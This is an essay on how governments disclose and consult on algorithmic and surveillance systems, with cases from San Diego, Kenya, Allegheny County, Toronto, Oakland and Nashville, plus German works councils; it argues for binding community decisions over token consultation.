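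> We want to use a computer score to choose which 1,000 of our 10,000 housing-benefit claims to investigate each year. It would use your claim, the bank statements you gave us, your council-tax record and the records of people who live with you. Only our fraud investigators would see the score, and we would delete it after a year. Our supplier would store the data but could not use it for other customers. We could end the contract at three months' notice. We tested the score on last year's files. Of the 1,000 people it picked, 750 had done nothing wrong. It wrongly picked 17 in every 100 single parents, and 5 in every 100 other claimants. The score found 50 more overpayments than our investigators found without it, worth about £200,000 in total. It would cost £260,000 a year. We could instead carry on as now, or spend the money on more investigators. You could not opt out. If the score picked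 you, we would keep paying you while we investigated, and you could ask an officer to review the reasons. You can object to the whole plan by phone, by post or at the meeting on 12 February. Councillors vote on 20 March and may say no.

The figures are invented, but they show how a deployer can mislead people without lying. The score picked out 250 real overpayments averaging £4,000, so the supplier could advertise that it finds £1 million a year. Investigators choosing the same number of files without it had found 200, so the score added only 50, worth £200,000. That is more than the £90,000 licence fee but less than the full cost of £260,000, which includes the city's spending on staff, data links and appeals. An average can also mislead. Across all claimants, 7.5 in every 100 were wrongly picked, but the rate for single parents was more than double that, so giving them only the average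 would have understated their risk.

Some readers would still approve the score, perhaps because they expect it to deter fraud, while a single parent might well refuse. Either could give a reason based on the notice. The notice also has to reach them, and the care.data leaflet often did not reach people.

### Impact reports and use policies

The full evidence behind such a notice belongs in longer documents. Under San Diego's TRUST Ordinance, a city department that wants surveillance technology must write an impact report and a use policy before it asks suppliers for proposals. The law followed an outcry over undisclosed uses of streetlight cameras. *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), by the City of San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, divides the impact report into twelve items, including the cost and who will pay it, where the technology may be used, whether an outside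 company will handle the data, and what happened in other cities that used it, including failures and court rulings. The department must also include every public comment and the department's reply to each.

The use policy's eleven items set out the permitted purposes, which jobs give access to the data, how long the city keeps the data, who else may receive it and the sanctions for violations. The council may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

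These items cover most of the disclosure list, but none requires error rates by group. The department must consider whether the technology could fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, but it can answer in general terms, without figures. It must also explain why each alternative is "inadequate or less effective", so it fills in the form after rejecting them. The use policy has no item on how a resident can complain or get out of the system. These weaknesses matter more because the department that wants the technology writes the documents. The Privacy Advisory Board, which advises the mayor and council, reviews both documents, but if it doesn't act within 90 days, the department can go to the council without the board's opinion.

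Early publication also has the drawback that nobody can know the product's error rates or the contract terms before the city has picked a supplier. Residents at the compulsory public meeting may know even less, because the meeting comes before the department submits its impact report, which must include their comments. A department could address both problems by bringing a draft of the report to the meeting and publishing an updated version once it has a preferred bid, before the council votes.

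### Data protection impact assessments and the Huduma Namba

The organisation responsible for the data writes a data protection impact assessment before processing starts if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, which resembles European law, requires the assessment to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out the planned safeguards. It does not require the price, the supplier's contract or proof that the system works. It also does not require the organisation to publish the assessment, so the organisation can comply without informing any of the people affected.

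Kenyan courts have stopped national systems because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment. In March 2019 officials collected biometric and other personal data across the country for a new identity scheme, the Huduma Namba. The Data Protection Act, which covers these assessments in section 31, came into force that November. A year later the government announced the rollout of a Huduma Card without having done an assessment. Katiba Institute, which litigates over Kenya's constitution, challenged the rollout. The data commissioner argued, among other things, that the Act applied only from the day it came into force. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the High Court judge replied that the right to privacy came from the constitution, which was older than the Act, so section 31 put no new burden on the state. He quashed the rollout and ordered the government to do an assessment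 before processing data or issuing cards.

Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed* reports that officials had by then put the scheme's cost at 10 billion shillings, about $90 million, and said they had issued more than ten million cards. An assessment at that stage could still improve the safeguards, but it could hardly inform the decision whether to have the scheme. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order and lost. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges thought the state had come to court too late and was already complying.

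The government then made the same mistake with the successor, Maisha Namba. The High Court paused it in December 2023, again because there was no assessment (Biometric Update, *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*). When the court lifted the pause in February 2024, 600,000 applications for identity cards were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. That July, in a constitutional case, Justice Lawrence Mugambi paused the scheme again, reasoning that the damage would be difficult to undo if it turned out to be unconstitutional (Biometric Update, *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*). He let it resume less than three weeks later, after government lawyers told him that about 1.2 million applicants could not get their cards and an official warned that some Kenyans were losing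 job opportunities (Biometric Update, *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on*).

A missing assessment is a strong reason to stop a system that nobody depends on yet, but a much weaker one once people need the system to get an identity card. A government that wanted the assessment to matter would keep issuing the old card until the assessment was finished. Hardly anyone depended on Worldcoin, and the High Court of Kenya ordered the companies behind it to destroy the biometric data within seven days.

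### What algorithm registers leave out

An algorithm register is a public website where government bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. Each body writes its own entries, often when the tool is already running, so a register is more useful for finding out that a system exists than for deciding whether to have one. One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes how health inspectors prioritise new care providers for attention. It gives the tool's purpose and its method, which is a decision tree, and lists the tool as in use with a data protection impact assessment.

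In Britain, central government departments must publish such records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. A private count, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, lists 136 from 73 public bodies. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the departments' records as a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That somewhat overstates their coverage, because the target included only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and left out arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies partly independent of ministers. The wider public sector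 is free not to take part under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, so a council's fraud score or a police force's licence-plate cameras need not appear.

The Dutch register is much larger. It had 109 entries when it opened in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024, a fraction of the risky algorithms in government use, as Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024) pointed out. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations. At least a third of the country's 342 municipalities had still published nothing, among them Maastricht and Gouda. Breda, one of the ten largest municipalities, had two entries, while the small town of Asten had 13. This is probably because Asten registers its algorithms more thoroughly, since it is unlikely to use six times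 as many as Breda.

No one knows what share of Dutch government algorithms the register covers, because there is no full list of those in use. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that it planned to register all its "impactful" algorithms by the end of 2026. In another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it had asked its own auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Australia instead requires each agency to publish a statement about its use of AI, but researchers found that many statements were hard to locate or contained little meaningful information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

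A system may exist even if a resident finds no entry for it in a public register. She can ask the public body for the system's impact assessment, contract and test results, under a freedom of information law if there is one. If there is an entry, it helps if she can respond to it. Helsinki and Amsterdam provide feedback channels with their city registers (Mushkani, 2026, *Voices in the Loop*).

### When to ask again

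Consent to one use does not cover another, as the Havasupai case showed, and Kenyan judges have applied the same principle to companies. In the Worldcoin case, the High Court of Kenya held that a single consent cannot cover a broad and indefinite range of processing. The same court upheld an award of 500,000 shillings against the Moja Expressway Company, which had kept using an employee's picture in its publicity after he left. While employed there, he had agreed to the use of his picture, but consent is not "static or permanent", as *Kenya's data protection framework* (2026) puts it.

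If a city consulted its residents about every change, they would soon stop answering, so it should ask again only when a change would give a reasonable person reason to answer differently. A new purpose gives such a reason, for instance if police start using cameras meant for finding stolen cars to find people with unpaid fines. A new recipient does too, such as an immigration agency that gets access to the records. A new capability can matter just as much, even if the purpose and the users stay the same. For example, a software update might enable the cameras to recognise drivers' faces. The city need not ask again when it replaces a broken camera with the same model, because that changes nothing residents were asked about.

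San Diego requires departments to get new council approval before using a technology for a purpose or in a location outside its approved policy. The rule for new capabilities is looser. The City of San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advises departments that the council "may need to approve" changes to a system's risks. Departments must list upgrades in an annual report, but the report is not due until 1 February of the following year, so residents could wait eleven months to read about an upgrade made in March. It would be safer to keep a new function switched off until the council approves it.

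None of these triggers works if the original purpose was too broad. If the policy says the cameras are for "public safety", hardly any police use will count as new. Residents can hold the department to a narrower purpose, such as "finding stolen cars and suspects in violent crimes". The city should ask the body that approved the original purpose to decide on any new one. It should ask separately whether the new purpose may apply to records already collected, because drivers photographed last year had no chance to take it into account.

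### What a deployer can keep back

Deployers have good reasons to withhold some details. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that publication can endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm commercial interests or let people game a process. Deployers can still disclose most of the list, because residents rarely need the details that would cause these harms.

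Security is the strongest reason for withholding information. An exact map of cameras helps a car thief choose his route, and a description of how a city detects intruders on its network helps the intruders. San Diego's departments can leave out exact locations but must report where they used the technology by council district or police area, which is enough to show whether one neighbourhood has most of the cameras. If the law forbids publishing an audit's results, staff must give the council a confidential report as far as the law allows, so someone outside the department still sees them.

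Trade secrets justify withholding less information than suppliers tend to claim. A competitor might profit from a fraud-scoring system's source code, but could not rebuild the system from its price or the share of single parents it wrongly flags. San Diego's ordinance requires disclosure of surveillance contracts, including any non-disclosure agreements, to the extent the law permits. A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can require bidders to accept publication of test results.

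The risk of gaming depends on which fact the city discloses. If reporting a change of address late raises a claimant's score, publishing this will encourage claimants to report on time, which the city wants anyway. But if the city publishes a rule that flags undeclared deposits above £500, a fraudster will deposit £490. The city could disclose that the score uses bank deposits but withhold the threshold. People won't change their family size to lower a fraud score, so the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding that family size counts. The city should tell residents what kind of information it is withholding, why, and who outside the department has seen it, so that they can dispute the omission.

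## Telling real consultation from token consultation

Residents can be fully informed about a data system and still have no influence over it. A deployer may publish the costs and error rates, hold meetings and collect replies months after it has made its decision. To outsiders, this looks much like a consultation in which officials were willing to change their minds, because both produce attendance figures and a summary of comments.

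### Two collections of projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They found the papers by searching computing conferences, recorded what the participants could influence and who had chosen them, and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, such as the facts it used or its thresholds. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Sixty-eight projects gathered preferences through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. One industry researcher told the interviewers, "When I say participatory,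 I mean two hours," and added that this was better than nothing.

Some projects never reached the affected group. Teachers played the part of children in designing a robot, and actors played patients for a health-counselling chatbot. A technology company asked its own employees to speak for their demographic groups.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues built their sample, because a project whose participants rejected AI was unlikely to lead to a paper about designing an AI system. The sample also leaves out most work published outside computing conferences.

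Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 participatory AI projects gives a much more positive picture. It classes 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72. Mushkani started with 95 projects from an earlier collection, added others through searches mainly in English and German, and coded each one from public documents.

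The two pictures differ mainly because the collections had different entry rules. The atlas included only projects whose documents showed a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions. User testing without such influence did not qualify. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 80 ask users once about a screen and 20 share real decisions. A researcher who searched for papers that mention participation could find all 100 and accurately report that most are shallow, while one who admitted only projects with influence would find the 20 and accurately report that most are deep. Neither collection shows how common real influence is.

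The collections also cover different kinds of work. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, many of which never produced a computing paper. Its entry rule is also weaker than it sounds, because a project can qualify with a documented channel for influence that nobody has used, such as a feedback form on a public algorithm register. Mushkani acknowledges that some entries are doubtful, and marks 61 of the 131 records as either cautious inclusions or candidates for review.

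In both collections, participation rarely extended to the model itself. Participants could influence the model in a tenth of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The atlas records participation in model development in nine of 131 projects and in training in 16. People affected by a fraud score therefore seldom get a say in what it predicts or what score triggers an investigation, although those choices largely determine whom it harms.

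### Allegheny County's screening tool

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a computer score to help decide whether a report of possible child neglect needs an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from more than 100 facts about the people connected with the report, using records that include mental-health treatment and jail bookings. In the tool's first version, the score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated, among other things, how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The highest scores triggered an investigation unless a supervisor overrode them.

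Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question of whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the tool. The county answers that community engagement was a priority and lists six meetings. Three early meetings collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open meetings, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The county also says that feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example.

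Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, read that document alongside 21 others from three American cases, noting whose views appeared and what came of them. They conclude that Allegheny's documents substitute professionals for families. The outside views they report come from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, while families appear only as people whose data the tool uses. Pandey and Saxena also found no official record of the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, though other researchers had heard it from affected families.

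Their reading is slightly too stark. Hornby Zeller Associates, a firm the county hired to evaluate the launch, listed "consumer groups" among those who attended the meetings, which in social services normally means organisations of people who use them. According to its evaluation, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the meetings also discussed whether the tool might worsen racial or economic disparities. And a study of documents cannot prove that no parent spoke at an open meeting. But if one did, the county published nothing that would let anyone check whether it had any effect.

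Hornby Zeller's evaluation is more damaging on timing than Pandey and Saxena's criticism, because it describes the meetings as "informing" outsiders about "the County's decision" to use predictive modelling. Even the call screeners seem to have joined the design process late. When asked what would have prepared them better, some said that their office should have tested the tool before launch, or that they should at least have had some input into it. The county attributes its decision to leave race out of the model to its researchers, who found that race added little accuracy, and to its administrators, ethicists and lawyers, rather than to the meetings.

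The county has a better case on the merits of the tool. Its researchers found that staff had been turning away one in four of the children the model rated highest risk and investigating 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases. Two outside ethicists argued that it would be hard to justify using anything less accurate than the best available predictor. Stanford researchers later found that the tool helped staff identify more children who needed help, without a rise in the proportion investigated, and that the gap between black and white children in case openings narrowed. They found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent. Pandey and Saxena cite a separate study in which the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent racial disparity in decisions to investigate, but staff using their own judgement reduced it to 9 per cent.

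The tool may well be an improvement on what came before, but that does not make the consultation real, because a deployer can reach a good decision without listening to anybody. The county's published record contains no sign that anyone at the six meetings could have changed the decision on whether to use the tool at all. The county also replied to the ethicists that it saw no cause for concern about consent, because the tool used only data that its screeners could already see. It seems to have done better since. For a later project, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists families who had received services, and fathers in particular, first among the groups consulted.

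### Sidewalk Toronto

In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs consulted on a far larger scale. In October 2017 the company, a sister of Google, won a competition to plan Quayside, 12 acres of underused land beside Lake Ontario. Waterfront Toronto, an agency set up by the federal, provincial and city governments, ran the competition. Sidewalk proposed a neighbourhood of timber towers and heated pavements in which sensors would help manage traffic, energy and waste. The company held a town hall that November and four large public roundtables in 2018, and a panel of 36 residents chosen by lot also studied the project. By the time it published its full plan, the company said it had engaged more than 21,000 people in person.

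Much of the opposition concerned data. In October 2018 Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising the company, resigned because it would not guarantee that other firms in the district would remove identifying details from data as they collected it. Bianca Wylie, a Toronto open-government campaigner, objected to the whole arrangement. She argued that governments should have settled the rules for data in public space first, instead of letting a vendor write a plan and then asking residents about it.

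In February 2019 the *Toronto Star* reported, based on leaked documents, that Sidewalk hoped to develop land well beyond Quayside and to receive a share of property taxes and development charges there. Opponents formed the #BlockSidewalk campaign the same month, and in April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project. The plan Sidewalk published in June was more than 1,500 pages long and covered a district of about 190 acres. Waterfront Toronto's chair, Stephen Diamond, publicly objected to the district's size.

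The agency could refuse the plan, and it used that power to bargain. Under terms agreed on 31 October 2019, the project shrank back to 12 acres. Sidewalk also gave up its proposed Urban Data Trust, a new body to oversee data collected in the district, and accepted that existing privacy law and public institutions would govern the data instead. The agency took over the choice of development partners.

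Sidewalk withdrew on 7 May 2020, shortly before the agency's board was due to hold its final vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic and said it had become too difficult to make the 12-acre project financially viable without sacrificing core parts of the plan. Opponents claimed the withdrawal as a victory. Both accounts are probably partly true, since the company had hoped to earn part of its return on the land it gave up in October.

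It is harder to tell what the roundtables achieved, because the biggest concessions came after a leak, a campaign and a lawsuit, and the agency that secured them was free to refuse the project. Still, the changes made in Toronto between June and October 2019 can be identified, whereas the county's account of Allegheny contains no change that came from a member of the public. Attendance is a poor guide to whether a consultation has influence, because Sidewalk could have met 21,000 people and still developed its 190 acres if the agency had been unable to refuse.

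### The Gunning principles

English courts use the Gunning principles to tell real consultation from token consultation. The principles come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), in which parents challenged a London council's plans to close and merge schools. They require a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their replies into account. They apply whether the body has a duty to consult or chooses to do so, but they generally do not bind companies.

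The Supreme Court applied them to a benefits scheme in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Haringey, another London council, had lost part of its government funding for council-tax relief and proposed to pass the loss on to working-age claimants. Its consultation papers implied that there was no other way to cover the shortfall, but the council had considered raising council tax, cutting services and drawing on its reserves, and rejected all three. The court held the consultation unlawful because people could not respond sensibly without knowing that alternatives existed. However, it did not order Haringey to consult again, and the scheme remained in place.

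The principles allow a council to have a favourite option if it is still willing to change its mind. This is sensible, since it is hard to comment on a plan with no content. But a deployer can meet the principles and still keep the important decision out of the consultation. A public body has considerable freedom over what it consults on, so a council might decide on the cameras privately and then consult impeccably about where to put the warning signs. It also does not have to answer everyone. In the *Coughlan* case in 1999, the Court of Appeal said that "consultation is not litigation" and that a public body need not publicise every submission it receives.

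Three further questions cover these gaps: whether the answer could have been no, who set the agenda, and whether each objection got a written reply. A resident or journalist can usually check all seven points from documents and dates.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Was the plan still open to change? | Whether the deployer signed a contract or announced a decision before asking |
| Did people have enough information? | Whether they learned of the costs, the risks and the alternatives the deployer had rejected |
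| Did they have enough time? | How many weeks they had after the last document and translation came out |
| Did the decision-makers consider the replies? | What they received, and how long they had it before deciding |
| Could the answer have been no? | Who had the power to drop the plan, and what dropping it would have cost |
| Who set the agenda? | Who wrote the questions, and whether anyone outside could add one |
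| Did each objection get a written answer? | Whether the deployer published the objections with a reply and a reason for each |

Adding these up into a score would be a mistake. If nobody could have dropped the plan, the consultation was token on whether to have the system, however well it did on the other six. It may still have been real on a smaller decision. For example, users who tell a design team that an explanation is confusing can get it rewritten, even if nobody asked them whether the system should exist. The test therefore has to be applied to each decision separately, and a deployer that says it "consulted on the cameras" should say which decision it means.

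The question about written answers addresses a problem described by Pandey and Saxena, who argue that officials record comments in categories chosen beforehand, and that a demand not to have the system at all seldom fits any of them. If the form has boxes for "privacy", "cost" and "signage", officials record "do not build this" as a privacy concern, and the standard reply is a better privacy notice. Their evidence is three cases interpreted by two readers, which is too little to show that this happens everywhere. Even so, the remedy takes little work. The deployer can publish objections in the words people used and give outright opposition its own heading. Because 500 objections may contain only a dozen arguments, one public reply to each argument is enough.

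### The test applied to an invented case

Suppose that in January the camera city's police department signs a five-year contract for the 200 cameras, with a cancellation fee equal to one year's payments. From 1 March to 12 April it consults the public through an online form. The form asks about the design of the warning signs, the languages of the leaflet and the colour of the poles, and ends with a box for other comments. On 14 April the department sends the council a report recommending approval, and announces that it answered 86 per cent of the public's requests and acted on 78 per cent.

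| What people asked for | Received | Answered in writing | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to signs, leaflets or poles | 820 | 820 | 779 |
| Shorter storage or limits on who may search | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Fewer cameras, or none | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 860 | 784 |

The percentages are correct but almost worthless. The 820 requests about signs, leaflets and poles came from questions the police chose to ask, and granting them required very little from the department. The other 180 were objections to the system itself, which people had to raise in the box at the end. The department answered 40 of those (22 per cent) and acted on five (less than 3 per cent). Even the 779 successes may amount to very few changes, because if 600 people ask for a leaflet in Spanish, a single translation counts as 600 successes.

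The consultation gave people a reasonable amount of time, since six weeks is enough to fill in a form, but it fails on most of the other questions. The police had signed the contract seven weeks before they asked anyone, and they set the agenda. People learned nothing about the cost or about other ways to find stolen cars. Nobody can have given 180 objections much thought in the two days before the report went out. The council could still vote no in May, but it would have to pay a year's fees for nothing, and it would be voting on a report that left 140 objections unanswered. The consultation was real on the colour of the poles but close to token on whether to have the cameras, and only the council's vote keeps it from being wholly token on that question.

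Now suppose the city consults the public before signing anything, starting with whether to have cameras and how long to keep the records. It receives 600 requests. The council approves the cameras but cuts storage from a year to 30 days, drops the cameras planned outside the mosque and publishes its reasons for rejecting everything else. These changes satisfy only 90 requests, because half of the people who replied wanted no cameras and others wanted more. The adoption rate is 15 per cent rather than 78, although the public had far more influence.

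An adoption rate is informative only alongside a list of what people asked for and what they could ask for. In its account of the later project, Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that "all input was incorporated", an adoption rate of 100 per cent. Families, judges and paediatricians seldom agree on everything, so a deployer that can accept every suggestion has probably not heard, or not counted, the ones it would have had to refuse. The rate might instead reflect unusual openness.

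### Consultation without a veto

Officials sometimes reply that this asks too much, because they promised only to listen. In their view, a council that hears every objection to the cameras and then approves them has kept its promise, and voters can judge it for that decision. They argue that requiring more would let the people who submit the most forms decide.

The officials are right that losing is not evidence of a sham. San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras against its privacy board's advice, and a council may do that after weighing the advice seriously. The test is whether someone with authority could have said no, so a council that keeps the final decision can pass. But the officials cannot rely on this defence after the decision, when it is too late to change it. Even if they never promised a veto, they did promise that the replies might affect the outcome, and people gave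 up their evenings on that understanding.

Deployers also leave unclear how much influence they are offering. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes gathering input for somebody else's decision from binding power over how a system operates, and criticises the phrase "engaged stakeholders" for covering both. A deployer can avoid this confusion by stating at the start who will decide, when, and which parts of the plan are already fixed. Some people will then stay away, but that is more honest than letting them take part under a false impression. Those who want a power to refuse will know they have to get it another way.

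### Whether deep participation can scale

The objection that full participation is impractical is harder to answer. A system may handle millions of records and change every month, and the people it affects have jobs. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean participants coming to the office and making every decision alongside the designers, until "they don't have a life to live". Participation also costs money. The post on the OECD's site describes a crisis-reporting system in Malawi that community councils are meant to oversee, where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical budget for developing an AI system.

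Some designers have tried to get round this by training a model on a few people's judgements and using its predictions in place of theirs. Mushkani trained such a model on the Montréal residents' ratings and used it to map about 45,000 street images across the city. The map is useful for finding streets worth visiting, but a photograph leaves out much of what makes a street welcoming.

A model of people's preferences is a bad way to obtain their agreement, because it records only what they thought when they were asked. In one project that Delgado and colleagues describe, participants taught a model how to share out resources by choosing between pairs of options. Some at first favoured whatever was close to them. As they worked through the choices, they started to wonder about poverty and other people's needs, and by the end many had changed their priorities. The researcher compared modelling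 their values to "trying to hit a moving target". A model also cannot object to the question, as Arnstein's Denver residents did.

Most of the decisions that need deep participation do not multiply with the number of records. The camera network may read a million plates a day, but the city needs only one rule on how long to keep the records, one list of permitted purposes and one decision on whether to have the cameras. A panel could consider those in a few weekends. The city does not need to consult residents about each search or the position of every pole.

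This works less well for a model that one company sells to thousands of public bodies. A panel in one city can't decide what data goes into it, and Delgado and colleagues doubt that the usual methods of participation extend to such decisions at all. The city can still decide whether to buy the product and what to use it for. A small exercise can also be worse than none, contrary to what the researcher with the two-hour sessions believed. Two hours spent improving a screen do no harm if the deployer describes them accurately, but if it cites them as proof that the community supports the system, the next people to object will be told that the public has already had its say.

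## Giving the community a decision that binds

A police department that has promised only to listen may hear 500 objections and install its cameras anyway. It can't do that where someone outside the department has a binding say. In some American cities, the elected council has a binding say. In German workplaces, a council elected by the employees has one, and for an Indigenous people, it belongs to whichever institution the people itself recognises.

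### Surveillance ordinances in American cities

American police can often get equipment without any elected official voting on it. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide from a group that campaigns for such laws, lists the usual routes: federal programmes that hand over military equipment for the cost of shipping, federal grants, private foundations that buy devices and lend them to the police, and gifts from wealthy residents. A surveillance ordinance closes these routes by requiring a vote on the technology, whoever pays for it. Many ordinances draw on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The usual steps are:

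1. The police write an impact report and a use policy.
2. An advisory body, if the city has one, reviews both documents and makes a recommendation.
3. The council publishes the documents and hears the public at an open meeting.
4. The council approves or rejects the technology.
5. The police report every year on how they have used it.
6. If the police break the rules, residents can sue, though only some ordinances allow this.

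Oakland, California, has one of the stricter versions. Its council may approve a technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, and only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The ACLU's model bill (2024) requires the vote before the city asks suppliers for proposals. It also requires a new vote before the police use an approved tool for another purpose or share its data in a new way.

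More than 20 places have such a law, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. Counts differ partly because some include narrower measures. S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat* found 15 full ordinances in February 2020, and 25 places with some kind of limit or oversight a year later. The laws differ in strength. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found that all 14 required annual reports and 13 gave a council or another body the power to refuse. The exception was New York City, where the council could only require the police to report what they had. Eight of the 14 gave residents some right to sue. Seven places were actively using their law and four were not, possibly because those four were small and had bought nothing that needed a vote.

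### How often councils refuse

Outright refusals are uncommon. Seattle passed its surveillance ordinance in 2017, and by September 2021 its council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none, according to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. A working group of residents and advocates had asked the council to halve the 90 days that police keep licence-plate records. The council kept the 90 days, but the final policy limited searches to specific criminal investigations. In Berkeley, the police review commission approved all four technologies it reviewed.

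A law may be working even if the city has never refused a proposal, since police can drop those they expect to lose. In Somerville, Massachusetts, police withdrew requests for licence-plate readers and for BriefCam, a program that searches video footage, after councillors objected to the impact reports. This account comes from Restore the Fourth, which wants more such laws and so has a motive to credit the ordinance. Oakland's own minutes record a similar case. The chamber of commerce was to get $75,000 for cameras in Chinatown that would share footage with the police. After the privacy commission indicated that it could not recommend the grant, the sponsors withdrew it, and the money went to street lighting.

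The clearest refusal came in Nashville, Tennessee, where the outcome depended on the voting rule. Police had used Fusus, which lets them watch footage from private cameras whose owners have opted in, for two years. The council was supposed to review surveillance technology but had never seen the contract, which reached it in 2024 only because the contract's value went up. WPLN's *After a year of uncertainty, Nashville’s council rejects Fusus police surveillance tool* reports that the contract failed that December because it needed 21 votes and received 20, with 18 members against and two absent.

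After that refusal, the council voted 28 to 7 in March 2025 to clear the way for police to use a network of private cameras, according to Hoodline's *Nashville Council Approves Police Surveillance Network Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). Supporters called the ordinance's limits guardrails, while one council member called them "kind of a farce". In 2026 the council rejected 15 new downtown cameras by 20 votes to 15, but approved an armoured rescue vehicle and a $2 million mobile command post in the same safety plan. NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council reject controversial upgraded surveillance camera plan* adds that members had already removed two AI surveillance tools, LeoSight and Fivecast, after public backlash.

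Oakland's council went against the commission's advice in the most important case. In October 2025 the commission voted 4 to 2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, a company that supplies licence-plate readers to police across the country. More than 100 people signed up to speak when a council committee considered the contract in November, and Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) describes the vast majority as opposed. The committee split 2 to 2. In December the full council approved the contract 7 to 1. It could do so because Oakland's ordinance gives the council the binding decision, while the commission, the body that most resembles the community, can only advise.

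### Exemptions and evasions

Most of the laws have gaps. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* compared sixteen of them and found that fourteen have exceptions, such as for emergencies, large events and technical patches. Five do not cover technology that the police already had. The exception for patches could allow police to add face recognition through a software update. Detroit's ordinance lets the police use surveillance without prior approval in "exigent circumstances", and Pandey and Saxena point out that it lets the police decide what those are.

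Police can also rely on somebody else's equipment. After San Francisco passed its ordinance, its police used cameras belonging to private businesses to watch Black Lives Matter protests, without asking the city's elected board. Secrecy clauses in contracts are another obstacle, and only three of the 14 places Fidler studied banned them. Two more required the city to publish them.

Sometimes the police don't comply. Oakland's commission began reviewing licence-plate readers in 2019 and found that the police had not carried out regular audits or given the council annual reports. In 2021 it recommended that the council ban the readers for two years. The commission had no full-time staff to chase the missing records, so its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city that September as a private citizen, using the ordinance's right to sue (The Oaklandside, *Lauded as a national model*, 2021). The police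 kept using the readers while the case was pending. Hofer's organisation, Secure Justice, sued again in November 2025, this time alleging that the police had illegally shared plate data with agencies outside California, according to 48 Hills (2026).

San Francisco announced further safeguards for its licence plate readers in the autumn of 2026. *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) observes that similar laws already in force had failed to prevent questionable searches. Another rule will do little unless someone outside the police regularly checks the search records. A council can also weaken the ordinance itself, as San Diego's council did.

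### German works councils

Employees elect a works council to represent them in their workplace. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as "capable of", so an employer needs agreement for software that records who did what, even if it promises not to monitor anyone. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a company's Facebook page, because visitors could post comments there about individual employees. In 2018 it refused to exempt an ordinary spreadsheet. The rule would cover most workplace AI tools, since they usually require a login and keep a record of use.

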